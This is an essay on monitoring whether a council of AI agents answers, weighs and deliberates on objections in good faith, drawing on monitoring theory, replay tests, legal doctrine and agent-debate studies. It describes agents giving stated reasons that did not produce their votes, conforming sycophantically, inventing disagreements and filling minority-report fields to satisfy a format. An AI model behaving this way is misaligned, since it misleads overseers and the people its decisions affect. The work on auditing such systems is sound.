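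AI agents may need this rule as much as people do. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a proposed rule on refunds for delayed baggage and the comments on it, about half of which came from airlines. The model's draft favoured the airlines. When Raso gave it only four comments covering the main issues on both sides, its draft was closer to the rule the government adopted. This was one test of a model that is now old, but a council could easily run a similar test by duplicating some comments and checking whether the result changes.

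Resnick also warns against treating an objection as answered because the objector has given up. People get tired of arguing, or they trade objections ("I'll drop mine if you drop yours"). Such a trade leaves both problems unsolved. Agents in a council could make these trades in seconds, so a monitor should count "withdrawn" as an answer only if the trace also contains a reason that deals with the objection.

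Resnick suggests that before declaring consensus, the chair should state what the objection was and why the group thinks it has answered it, so that people can correct any misunderstanding. The council could easily adopt this by beginning each reply with a restatement of the objection and asking the clinic to confirm the restatement. A program can check for the confirmation. This would catch agents that answer an easier objection than the one the clinic made, but not agents that restate the objection correctly and then answer it badly.

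The American National Standards Institute relies more on paperwork. Under the rules in ANSI (2025), an organisation that develops a national standard has to try to resolve every objection related to the proposal. It must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the organisation must also tell the objector how to appeal, and it must report the objection and the attempt to resolve it to the people voting on the standard. The voters can then respond, confirm their vote or change it.

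Most of these steps are events, so a program could check them. The report to the voters would be particularly useful in a council where one agent handles the correspondence:

G (unresolved(i) → (¬finalvote W reported(i)))

Here i is the objection's identifier, and "reported" should mean that every voting agent has received the clinic's objection and the attempted answer. The rule gives the clinic a second chance to persuade the voters, even if the agent that wrote the answer would never have changed its mind.

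Neither organisation has a rule for deciding whether a reply is adequate. The IETF relies on the chair's judgement, which can be appealed. ANSI requires written reasons and an appeals process, which can consider whether a technical issue received due process. A council that followed either model would need somebody outside the original exchange to hear appeals. A program could check only that an appeal was available and that somebody decided it.

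### Objections in a typed deliberation system

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), a system that builds some of this record automatically. One of its four agents defines the problem, one generates ideas, one challenges them and one combines the results. The agents submit their views privately before discussing them. Each move in the discussion names its target, which may be an earlier move, and must be one of 14 types, such as "propose", "challenge", "ground" (tie a point to evidence) or "update" (revise one's own position). The software rejects any move that doesn't fit the format and prompts the agent again.

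This makes it easy to find every challenge and its target, but the answers are harder to find. Prakash writes that a challenge "invites" the other agents to defend, refine, update or concede, but only "update" is one of the 14 types. To check clause 5, a monitor would need the three missing types and a rule that a challenge requires one of these four responses.

Each session ends with a "decision packet" containing the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report, the next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision. The water council's packet might require the council to reconsider if the tanker fails an inspection. Because a failed inspection is an event, a monitor could detect it and stop the crew from closing the main until the council had met again.

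A DCI session can end when no "blocking" objection remains, which sounds close to clause 5. But the published algorithm first checks whether one option's score is far enough ahead of the next, and ends the session if it is, so it can choose an option to which somebody still has a fatal objection. It also doesn't define "blocking" in a way that a program could apply without judgement. If two rounds pass without agreement, a fallback rule picks a winner, which happened in 51% of sessions.

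Prakash compared DCI with a single agent using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 45 tasks. Another model scored the quality of the results out of 10:

| | DCI | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.24 | 8.84 |
| Quality when the task required combining partial information | 9.56 | 9.25 |
| Quality on routine tasks | 5.39 | 7.88 |
| Results with a minority report | 98% | 0% |
| Objections listed per task | 3.8 | 7.3 |
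| Tokens (pieces of text processed) per task | 237,565 | 3,809 |

DCI used about 62 times as many tokens and did worse overall, but it beat an unstructured debate among four agents by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks. A version without the typed moves scored 8.32 on a smaller set of tasks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the typed moves contributed.

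The minority reports would most interest anyone who wants to check a procedure, but the 98% figure mostly shows that the software filled in a required field. On routine tasks, the agents invented disagreements about simple problems, so some reports may describe a minority that never existed. The single agent wrote no minority reports but listed nearly twice as many objections as DCI. Which of the two an auditor preferred would depend on whether they counted reports or objections, and neither count shows whether anyone answered the objections well.

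### When replies cost almost nothing

Many human procedures treat a written reply as a sign that somebody thought about the comment. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida argues that AI makes this sign unreliable, and imagines a US housing agency that uses AI to analyse the comments on a proposal and draft the replies, which one official then reviews. The public might receive longer and more personal replies than usual, even though nobody at the agency had read even the best comments in full.

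The argument can be expressed as a ratio:

P(detailed reply | considered) / P(detailed reply | not considered)

The higher the ratio, the better the evidence. Suppose officials who have considered a comment always write a detailed reply, and officials who haven't do so a quarter of the time. The ratio is then 4. An agent can write a detailed reply to anything in seconds, whether or not it has considered the comment, so both probabilities are close to 1. The ratio is then also close to 1, and a detailed reply is almost no evidence that the agent considered the comment.

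Critics of the American system could respond that the ratio was never high. Agencies put a lot of work into a proposal before they invite comments, and by then may be too attached to it to change their minds. Nachmany's *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond* quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's complaint that agencies pay serious attention to only some comments and may send the rest to contractors "to be ignored".

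Aida accepts that this may happen, though the evidence on how often is unclear, and gives two reasons why AI could make it worse. First, people who have to write a defence of their decision sometimes notice that it is weak and change their minds, which can't happen if a model writes it for them. Second, an agency can tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee with the same instructions might develop doubts and raise them. Aida thinks a model is less likely to, and that even a neutral prompt could produce a more closed-minded reply than a person would write, because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

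The critics are probably right that many human replies were perfunctory, but such replies are often easy to recognise. The EPA's clause didn't explain why the controls would still be cost-effective. Claude 3.5's shortcomings were also easy to see in Raso's test, because it answered some comments with bare conclusions and left out others. A current model could write a plausible paragraph for every comment, which a court might accept, and this would make it harder to tell whether anyone had considered the objections.

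Aida's point about writing applies less clearly when the decision-makers are AI agents. Nachmany quotes the regulatory scholar Bridget Dooling as saying that "the writing is the thinking". This could also hold for a language model, since the text it writes before a vote becomes part of its input when it votes. The benefit is lost if a separate agent writes the replies and the voters never see them. Even if the voters do see the replies, one would have to compare runs with and without them to find out whether they affected the vote.

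Aida recommends that agencies disclose when they use AI to handle comments, and perhaps also the models and prompts. Disclosure would be easier for the water council, because its trace can include every prompt. If the agent that answered the clinic had been told to "explain why Tuesday is the best day", the clinic could cite that instruction in an appeal. A program could also flag any prompt from before the vote that names the preferred outcome. But it would miss a neutral prompt given to an agent that had already seen in a shared file that the other agents chose Tuesday.

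## Testing whether objections carried weight in the decision

Clause 6 requires the water council to weigh the objections. An adequate reply to an objection doesn't show that the council weighed it, because an agent can write a good answer to an objection that had no effect on its vote.

Whether an objection carried weight depends on what the council would have decided in other circumstances. Suppose one council keeps Tuesday because a tanker with a pump can supply the clinic, and would have chosen another day if no tanker had been available. A second council has the same discussion and makes the same decision, but would have kept Tuesday whatever the clinic wrote. Only the first council gave the objection any weight. The councils differ only in these hypothetical decisions, so their traces can be identical. When they are, any test that uses a single trace, even a perfect model judge, must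 pass both councils or fail both.

Logging each agent's private reasoning would make the trace longer, but two councils could still write the same reasoning. There is also some evidence that agents often change their minds before writing the reasoning that is supposed to explain the change. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open-weight model debate a question. They interrupted each agent after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer. Among agents that went on to change their answer, the forced answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% when agents reconsidered alone. The three models tested had 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

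### Requirements that compare runs

The requirement that objections carry weight is therefore a hyperproperty, which only a set of runs can satisfy or break. HyperLTL, an extension of the temporal logic used for clauses 1 to 3, can express many hyperproperties by adding ∀π ("for every run π") and ∃π′ ("there is a run π′"). Clause 6 might then read:

∀π ∃π′ G match(π, π′)

Here "match" compares the events at the same position in the two runs:

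- Where π has the clinic's objection, π′ has a stronger version of it.
- Where π has the decision to keep Tuesday, π′ has a decision to postpone.
- Everything else that reaches the council from outside is the same in both.

The test requires that for every run in which the council receives the objection and keeps Tuesday, there is another in which it receives a stronger objection and postpones. The agents' own messages can differ between runs, as long as the objection and the decision have fixed positions in the log.

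Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, proved exactly when a monitor can never reach a verdict on a formula of this form if it knows nothing about the system except the runs it has observed. This happens if and only if "match" is both:

- **non-reflexive**, meaning that some event doesn't match itself, and
- **serial**, meaning that for every event there is some possible event that would match it.

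Both conditions hold here. "Keep Tuesday" doesn't match itself, because the decisions have to differ, and every event has a conceivable partner. The monitor can never report a breach, however many runs it has seen, because a later run could supply a missing partner. It can never report success either, because a later run could have no partner.

The theorem doesn't cover every comparison of runs. If "match" were reflexive, each run could serve as its own partner and the formula would always hold. If "match" weren't serial, a single run containing an event that nothing could match would break the formula. Formulas that use only "for every" or only "there is" are also easier to monitor:

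| Form | Example | What observed runs can establish |
|---|---|---|
| ∀π ∀π′ | Any two objections with the same facts lead to the same decision, whoever sent them | A breach, from one pair of runs |
| ∃π ∃π′ | A stronger objection led to a different decision at least once | Success, from one pair of runs |
| ∀π ∃π′, with "match" as above | Whenever the council kept Tuesday, there is a run in which a stronger objection led it to postpone | Nothing |

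Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, likewise found that most formulas mixing "for every" with "there is" can't be monitored when the number of runs is unlimited. If the number is limited, a monitor can compare all the runs and give a verdict. But a council that relied on its real meetings would rarely find two repairs that match except for one objection.

### Replays as constructed runs

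AI agents, unlike people, can repeat a meeting without remembering the first one. An operator restores their memories, prompts and files to the moment before the objection arrived, changes the objection and reruns the meeting. The agents' tools have to work on copies of the real systems, so that a replay doesn't book a repair crew or email the clinic.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, show how such runs get round the limit on monitoring. They distinguish the traces a monitor observes from traces it constructs with a "generator", a function that takes observed traces and returns others. Running a program again with different inputs counts as a generator. The council's formula becomes:

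∀π ∃π′ ∈ replay(π) G match(π, π′)

The monitor observes a real meeting, constructs the replays and searches them for a partner, so it no longer has to wait for one to occur. Only the quantifier "for every" now ranges over observed runs. Chalupa and colleagues prove that formulas of this kind can be monitored for breaches whenever some finite set of observed runs could establish a breach.

In one of their experiments, a simulated robot moved around a grid towards a secret target, and the monitor had to detect whether the robot's visible route revealed the target. When the monitor sampled extra runs with the same public inputs, it typically found a leak after observing one or two real runs. Without the extra runs, it often needed hundreds of real ones, and sometimes found nothing after 2,048.

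The verdict's reliability depends on the generator. A "pass" is sound if the council could have produced every constructed run, which requires the same models, prompts and information. A "fail" is sound only if the generator covers every run that might have been a partner. Thirty replays can't do that, so finding no partner among them is only statistical evidence that none exists.

The operator also has to restore everything the agents knew. If the operator rebuilt run B from the trace alone, it would lack the shared file in which the agents had already chosen Tuesday. The agents might then deliberate properly, and the council would look better than it was. If the operator restored the file too, the agents would probably keep Tuesday however strong the objection became. Even with the file restored, the test assumes that the agents can't tell a replay from a real meeting.

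### Objections that deserve to lose

An objection can get all the weight it deserves and still lose. If the main is about to burst, a council that takes the clinic seriously may close the main on Tuesday with or without the clinic's email. The obvious test, which replays the decision without the objection and requires a different outcome, would fail this council and pass one that gave in to everybody.

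A better test is whether a stronger version of the objection would have changed the decision. This borrows from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons. To check this, one keeps the mechanism fixed and imagines different reasons. Someone who ignored a weak reason may still have a mechanism that would have responded to a good one.

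Fischer and Ravizza distinguished receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on them. They held that responsibility requires people to recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern, but to act on them only weakly, meaning that the mechanism behind their action would lead to a different action in at least one situation where there was sufficient reason for it. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man so afraid of leaving his house that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, but would run out if the house were on fire. The man reacts to one reason, yet he doesn't seem to respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires.

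A council could have the same defect, so one very strong objection isn't enough for a test. The operator should use a series of objections of increasing strength. Here are invented results for two councils:

| Message from the clinic | Council P postpones | Council Q postpones |
|---|---|---|
| A tanker would be fine | 5% | 10% |
| The original objection | 10% | 10% |
| No tanker can reach the clinic | 40% | 10% |
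| Also, three patients can't safely wait a day | 85% | 10% |
| Also, no hospital can take them | 97% | 60% |

Both councils respond to the original objection in the same way, and deleting it would probably change little in either. But council P becomes more likely to postpone as the reasons get stronger, while council Q, like Mele's man, reacts only to an emergency. A program can check that the percentages don't fall as the objection gets stronger, but a person has to decide whether each message is stronger than the one before and how fast the percentages should rise.

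### How many replays are enough?

Taken literally, the formula with replays is too easy to satisfy, because in enough replays the council will eventually postpone by chance. The requirement should therefore compare rates:

P(postpone | stronger objection) > P(postpone | original objection)

Suppose the council postpones in 10% of replays with the original objection, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 40% with the stronger one. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of replays needed for each version is approximately

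n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.09, or about 29. Other standard versions of the formula give 32 or 38, so 30 is a reasonable minimum. Smaller effects need far more: 196 replays of each version to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

If the council never postpones in 30 replays with the stronger objection, its true rate of postponing is probably below about 10%. If almost anyone would agree that this objection should win, such a low rate is strong evidence that the council ignores objections of this kind.

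Testing 20 objections takes 630 replays of a seven-agent meeting, even when one set of 30 unaltered replays serves as the baseline for all of them. If none of the objections mattered, about one in 20 would still seem to at the 5% significance level. It would make more sense to test a random sample of decisions, plus any that lead to a complaint, than to test every decision.

Counting individual votes shows more than counting decisions, since an objection might change two agents' votes without changing the result. But the agents influence each other, so 30 replays with seven votes each provide fewer than 210 independent observations. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters a group is equivalent to from how often its members were right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve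 rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 if they had reconsidered alone.

### Changes of mind without an objection

An operator who replays the decision without the clinic's objection needs to put something in its place. Otherwise the agents also lose a chance to reconsider, and that alone can change their answers.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five agents that all used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The agents first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer. It reconsidered alone in the first, saw the others' answers in the second, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

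Agents who saw the others' answers changed 47% of their own. In the control, where they reconsidered alone, they changed 37%. More than half of the changes in the first condition were on questions where the agents had also changed their answer alone. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when alone, they switched 960 (29.3%) to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers. The other agents' answers therefore had an influence, but a much smaller one than the 47% suggests.

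The amount of instability depends heavily on the model, and also on the wording of the instruction. On the same benchmark, agents reconsidering alone changed 12% of their answers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% with Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test with GPT-4o, agents changed 9% of their answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider. The water council therefore needs its own baseline, measured by replaying the decision with a neutral message of similar length in place of the clinic's objection. If that baseline were 37%, detecting a rise of 30 percentage points would take 40 replays of each version instead of 29.

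Opinions can also shift during a discussion for reasons other than the discussion itself. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six agents play Korean citizens debating a policy question for three rounds, with three agents on each side. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and they responded to each other more as the debate went on. The researchers then ran "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same split of opinion as they had after debating. For the main model, debating changed the final split by about a third of an agent per group beyond the variation between reruns, mostly on the one question that had divided the agents beforehand.

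If a trace shows that the council initially favoured Tuesday, heard the clinic and then switched to Wednesday, this is weaker evidence than it looks that the clinic's objection influenced the decision. The agents might have switched after further discussion without hearing the clinic.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether agents can stand in for a population. They surveyed 640 of these simulated citizens on eight questions from national surveys. Depending on the model, the answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, agents using the main model correctly matched which group was more favourable in the real survey only 49 times.

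Using real people's records didn't solve the problem. In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57% at the start and 59% both before and after the final three-day session. The researchers gave each model 498 agents based on records from the larger survey from which the panel was drawn. They chose records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The agents' initial support still ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and after the debates all six models had a majority against resuming. Again, sealed monologues gave similar results. A council can reasonably use an agent to think of stronger objections, but it shouldn't use simulated patients to estimate how many real patients would object.

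Lively disagreement doesn't show that agents are open to changing their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile on each turn. Under friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent's final choice was the same as its first.

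Qian then secretly instructed one agent in a pair to oppose the other. The other agent reported mild disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%, but changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition. Assigning an agent on the water council to argue the clinic's side would therefore make the trace look more impressive, but it might not change the decision.

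This doesn't show that the agents ignored good arguments. The questions had no correct answers, and all the agents had the same information, so their opponents may have had nothing new to tell them. A clinic with a treatment timetable does have new information to offer. When agents in the two-member groups reported strong agreement with a partner who had just disagreed with them, they changed their choice in 55% to 100% of cases, though each type of group had only 16 to 20 such cases.

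Some arguments also had an effect too small to change a choice. Qian asked one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to rate its earlier position from 1 to 7 after reading either its partner's argument or neutral filler of similar length. When both agents reported mild disagreement, the average rating was 5.8 after the argument and 6.7 after the filler. A council could use such ratings as a simple first check, since they need only one agent and one message. But a rating is only the model's own answer and may not predict the vote.

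### Influence for the wrong reasons

Even a well-designed replay measures only influence, and an objection can influence a decision without being weighed correctly. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the 960 changes to another agent's answer were 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 switches from one wrong answer to another. In the last version of the round, the agents also saw reasoning, and 487 answers changed only in that version. Of these, 146 became right and 166 became wrong.

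To see what made a wrong answer persuasive, the researchers selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. They told it that its previous answer had been the correct one and showed it a wrong answer from one other agent. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when it came alone, 78% when it came with text that looked like reasoning but didn't address the question, and 87% when it came with a plausible but false argument. Two other models adopted wrong answers less often. False arguments increased their errors, but the irrelevant text didn't consistently persuade them.

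Agents are also influenced by how many others share a view. In another experiment, GPT-4o saw answers from four other agents. It answered correctly 14% of the time if one of them was right, and 61% if two were. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) similarly reports that majority pressure made agents less likely to correct errors in logic puzzles. The clinic may be the only party that objects, so a council that gives much weight to how many parties share a view would tend to underrate the clinic's objection.

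The stated source of an argument also changes its effect. Jang and colleagues gave agents the same argument with different labels. Fewer agents changed sides when the label named another participant than when there was no label, but 81% to 93% changed sides when the label said they had written the argument themselves. Batra and colleagues found a similar preference for an agent's own text, and found that a description of a speaker's track record had more effect than the speaker's professional status. It can be sensible to consider a speaker's track record, but an agent's belief that it wrote an argument doesn't make the argument better.

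The council can test for this by running a second set of replays that change only features that shouldn't matter:

- The clinic sends the same objection twice.
- The email is longer but contains no new facts.
- The tone is angry instead of polite.
- A different agent passes the message on.

A council that weighs objections well should become more likely to postpone when the reasons for postponing get stronger, and should barely react to changes to irrelevant features. Somebody still has to decide which features are irrelevant. For example, repetition adds nothing if one clinic sends the same email twice, but it matters if a second clinic sends that email, because more patients are at risk.

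### Alexy's weight formula

Replays treat the weighing itself as a black box. The council could instead write down how much weight it gave each consideration, so that others can check the result. The best-known method comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who developed it to describe how constitutional courts balance conflicting principles. In its full form, the weight of principle i relative to principle j is

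W(i, j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here Iᵢ is how seriously one decision would harm principle i, and Iⱼ is how seriously the opposite decision would harm principle j. The W terms are the principles' abstract importance, and the R terms are the reliability of the underlying assumptions. Alexy scored light, moderate and serious harm as 1, 2 and 4, and used the same scale for abstract importance. Reliability is 1 for certain assumptions, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for ones merely not evidently false. Principle i wins if the result is above 1, and a result of exactly 1 is a tie.

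In the water council's case, principle i might be the patients' health and principle j a reliable water supply for the city, which a delayed repair would harm:

| | Harm | Importance | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health, if the repair goes ahead | Serious (4) | High (4) | Plausible (½) | 8 |
| Water supply, if the repair is delayed | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | Certain (1) | 4 |

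The result is 8/4 = 2, so the council should postpone. A program can check that the council filled in every rating before the vote and that its decision follows from those ratings. But if an agent rates the delay as serious instead of moderate, the result is a tie. If it also rates the clinic's claims as only "not evidently false", the repair goes ahead. An agent that had already decided to do the repair on Tuesday could easily choose ratings to justify it.

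The result also depends on which numbers the ratings are given. Suppose the council scores light, moderate and serious as 1, 2 and 3 and keeps the reliability scores unchanged. If it rates the delay as serious, the products are 4.5 for the patients and 6 for the water supply. The same ratings tied on Alexy's scale, but now they favour the repair.

Jürgen Habermas raised the more basic objection, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), that balancing has no rational standards, so judges weigh either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), complained that balancing looks neutral and precise while it avoids the moral argument that should decide the case. Alexy replied that people can make some of these judgements rationally. For instance, requiring health warnings on cigarette packets is clearly a light burden on tobacco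 companies, while the health risks of smoking are clearly serious. He presented the formula as a way to show an argument's structure, and accepted that every rating in it needs its own justification.

That is still useful for the council. If it records its ratings, the clinic can dispute a rating of "plausible" by sending its equipment manual, which is easier than disputing a statement like "we considered all the circumstances". The council could also ask an agent that doesn't know which day the others prefer to do the ratings. Replays can then test whether that agent's ratings change when the facts change.

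### Consistency with earlier decisions

A council that decides many similar cases leaves a record of how it weighed them. The philosopher John Horty's "reason model" of precedent, set out in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), can be used to check new decisions against that record. The model describes each case as a set of factors, each favouring one side. When a court decides for one side, it gives one or more of that side's factors as its reason, and so ranks that reason above all the losing side's factors taken together. Later decisions must not reverse any ranking in the record.

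Suppose that in March the council faced these factors:

- For postponing: the repair would interrupt dialysis, and no tanker was available.
- For going ahead: the crew was free only that day.

The council postponed and gave the interruption of dialysis as its reason. It thereby ranked

{dialysis} > {crew free only that day}

If the same two factors conflict on Tuesday, the council has to postpone, and any extra factor in the clinic's favour strengthens the case for postponing. But if the leak is also getting worse, the council may go ahead, because it has never ranked dialysis above that combination of factors. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. If the council goes ahead because the leak is getting worse, it adds {leak getting worse} > {dialysis} to the record.

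The stated reason matters as much as the result. If the council had given "dialysis and no tanker" as its reason for the March decision, that decision wouldn't bind it on a Tuesday when a tanker was available.

Once the factors are recorded, a program can make this check exactly by looking for two decisions that rank the same sets of factors in opposite ways. The requirement therefore has the "for every, for every" form, and a monitor can detect a breach from real decisions without replays. The clinic could also use the record to argue that the council had promised it more weight than it got.

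However, a council can be consistently wrong. If its first decision puts the crew's timetable above dialysis, the model requires it to repeat the mistake whenever the same factors conflict. Simple factors also don't record quantities, so a repair that affects two patients counts the same as one that affects 38, although Horty later extended the model to include magnitudes. And an agent can avoid following almost any precedent by finding a new factor, such as rain. The council could require a person to approve new factors, but that person would have to judge whether rain is a good reason to interrupt dialysis.

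An agent may also record a reason that didn't determine its decision. Replaying the meeting can help check this. If the council says that it went ahead because the leak was getting worse, the operator can change the leak report to show a stable leak and run the meeting another 30 times. If the council still goes ahead just as often, the worsening leak probably didn't determine the decision, and the ranking shouldn't go into the record.

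## Checking that agents deliberated in good faith

Clause 7 requires the water council's agents to deliberate in good faith. This covers at least three things:

- **Openness:** nobody fixed the outcome before the discussion.
- **Candour:** the reasons the agents give are the ones that produced their votes.
- **Willingness to revise:** the agents would change their view if somebody showed them that it was wrong.

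An agent can meet some of these conditions for good faith without meeting the others. Suppose Agent 2 tells everyone that it wants Tuesday because overtime is expensive, and no fact about dialysis would change its mind. It is candid but unwilling to revise its view. Agent 6 also cares about overtime and would switch to Thursday if the crew cost less that day, but it tells the clinic that it is worried about the leak. It would revise its view but isn't candid. Agent 7 arrives undecided, settles on Tuesday after two messages and ignores the rest of the discussion, so it was open to persuasion only at the start.

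The replays with stronger objections used for clause 6 already test willingness to revise. They show less about candour, because a council can give the clinic's objection its proper weight and still misreport why it chose Tuesday.

Habermas explained in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) why sincerity is hard to establish. He argued that anyone who makes a statement implicitly claims that it is true, that it is right to make it under shared norms, and that they mean it. Speakers can defend the first two claims with arguments, but not their sincerity, because an insincere speaker could give the same arguments. Other people can only check whether the speaker's later conduct is consistent with the statement.

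A program can read most of what the council's agents do after a decision. If Agent 4 promised the clinic a tanker, the trace can show whether it booked one, checked the pressure and reopened the decision when the tanker broke down. One repair involves only a few such actions, but a year of repairs provides enough to compare what the agents promised with what they did.

### How courts infer good faith

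American labour law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith. Since 1947 the statute has specified that neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession, so a failure to agree doesn't prove bad faith. The National Labor Relations Board therefore looks at all of a party's conduct, both at the bargaining table and away from it. In *Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), the Board listed signs of bad faith, including delaying tactics, arbitrary scheduling of meetings, going back on agreed terms and sending a negotiator with too little authority.

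A dispute at General Electric shows why the Board considers the signs together. In 1960 the company researched what its workers wanted, made what it called a fair and firm offer, and promoted it heavily to the workforce. It said it would change the offer if new facts justified it. In 1969 a federal appeals court upheld the Board's finding of bad faith, partly because the company had publicised its firmness so widely that it could hardly change position afterwards. Making a firm offer and talking to employees were both lawful, but the company had also withheld information and gone around the union.

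A council could keep a similar list across many meetings, tracking how often the final decision matches a preference recorded before the discussion, how often agents supply evidence when asked, and how often promised tankers arrive. None of these would prove much alone. A high match rate, for example, could mean that the council usually starts with the right plan and rarely needs to change it.

Courts are much more reluctant to find that an official's mind was closed. Officials who make rules often have strong opinions, and voters may have wanted them appointed for that reason. In 1979 a federal appeals court let the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission take part in making a rule on television advertising to children, although he had publicly criticised such advertising. Courts disqualify an official only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical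 to the decision. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever met this standard.

One reason may be that courts rarely allow anyone to question officials about their thinking. The rule comes from a long dispute over the prices that agents charged at the Kansas City stockyards. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture therefore had to consider the evidence himself, though his staff could sift it for him. Lawyers later questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that he should not have been questioned about this, because courts should respect an official's deliberations much as they respect a judge's. *Citizens to Preserve Overton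 Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows an exception after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was such an exception. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had begun pursuing the question soon after taking office, without mentioning that law, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

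The Court also held that, on the evidence before him, the Secretary could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, so his decision failed only for lack of candour. Checking whether the council's reasons justify choosing Tuesday would miss the same fault. So would checking only the official record, because much of the evidence about the census lay outside it. The Court did allow officials to have further, unstated reasons as long as the stated one is genuine.

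### What changes when a model decides

The operator of an AI council can get evidence that no court could get from a Secretary. The operator can read the agents' instructions, rerun the meeting, and examine each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. With access to the model itself, the operator can also examine its internal activity. The Supreme Court's main reason for restraint seems weak here, since reading an agent's prompt doesn't threaten its independence the way questioning might threaten a judge's. Privacy still matters, for example if a prompt contains patients' names.

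The same features make prejudgment easier. Even an opinionated official remains free to reconsider, but Ascher and Lewis write that an AI system's mind can be closed "at the push of a button". Depending on its prompt and its tendency to agree with users, a model may be unable to challenge the prompt's premises or acknowledge that a critical comment has merit. One line in a prompt could therefore be enough to satisfy the legal standard for prejudgment, which nobody has met in a challenge to a human official.

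A prompt can also encourage good faith. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests telling models to be forthright, consider competing perspectives and flag uncertainty. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told to be candid, generally declined to make objectively wrong legal arguments, though this may have been due to the model's design rather than the instruction. A prompt telling a council to keep an open mind shouldn't be enough to establish that it deliberated in good faith.

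### Disclosing prompts and removing suspect instructions

Ascher and Lewis argue that a US agency that relies on a language model to make rules must explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it validated the results and why it considers them reliable. They base this on agencies' existing duty to explain mathematical models. For the water council, the disclosure should cover everything that reached a voting agent before the vote, including standing instructions, stored memories, shared files and messages from the operator. It should also identify the model version. A program can compare the published prompt with the text the agent received and report any difference.

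Somebody then has to read the instructions and decide which are suspect. "Explain why Tuesday is the best day" names the outcome. "Finish every repair before the first frost" also rules out some days, but the city may be entitled to set that policy. The council could require every instruction to have a named author who is authorized to give it, and could publish policies before giving notice of a repair. A program can check both, but it can't determine whether a policy leaves the council a real choice.

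A replay can measure what a suspect instruction does. The operator replaces it with a neutral one of similar length and reruns the meeting, both with the clinic's original objection and with a much stronger one. In these invented results, each figure is the number of replays out of 30 in which the council kept Tuesday:

| | Original objection | No hospital can take the clinic's patients |
|---|---|---|
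| With "explain why Tuesday is the best day" | 29 | 28 |
| With a neutral instruction | 27 | 5 |

The instruction makes almost no difference with the original objection, so an operator who tested only that objection would think the instruction harmless. Its effect appears only with the stronger objection, which gives the council a very good reason to change its mind. With the instruction, the council almost never does, so this test comes close to measuring closed-mindedness directly.

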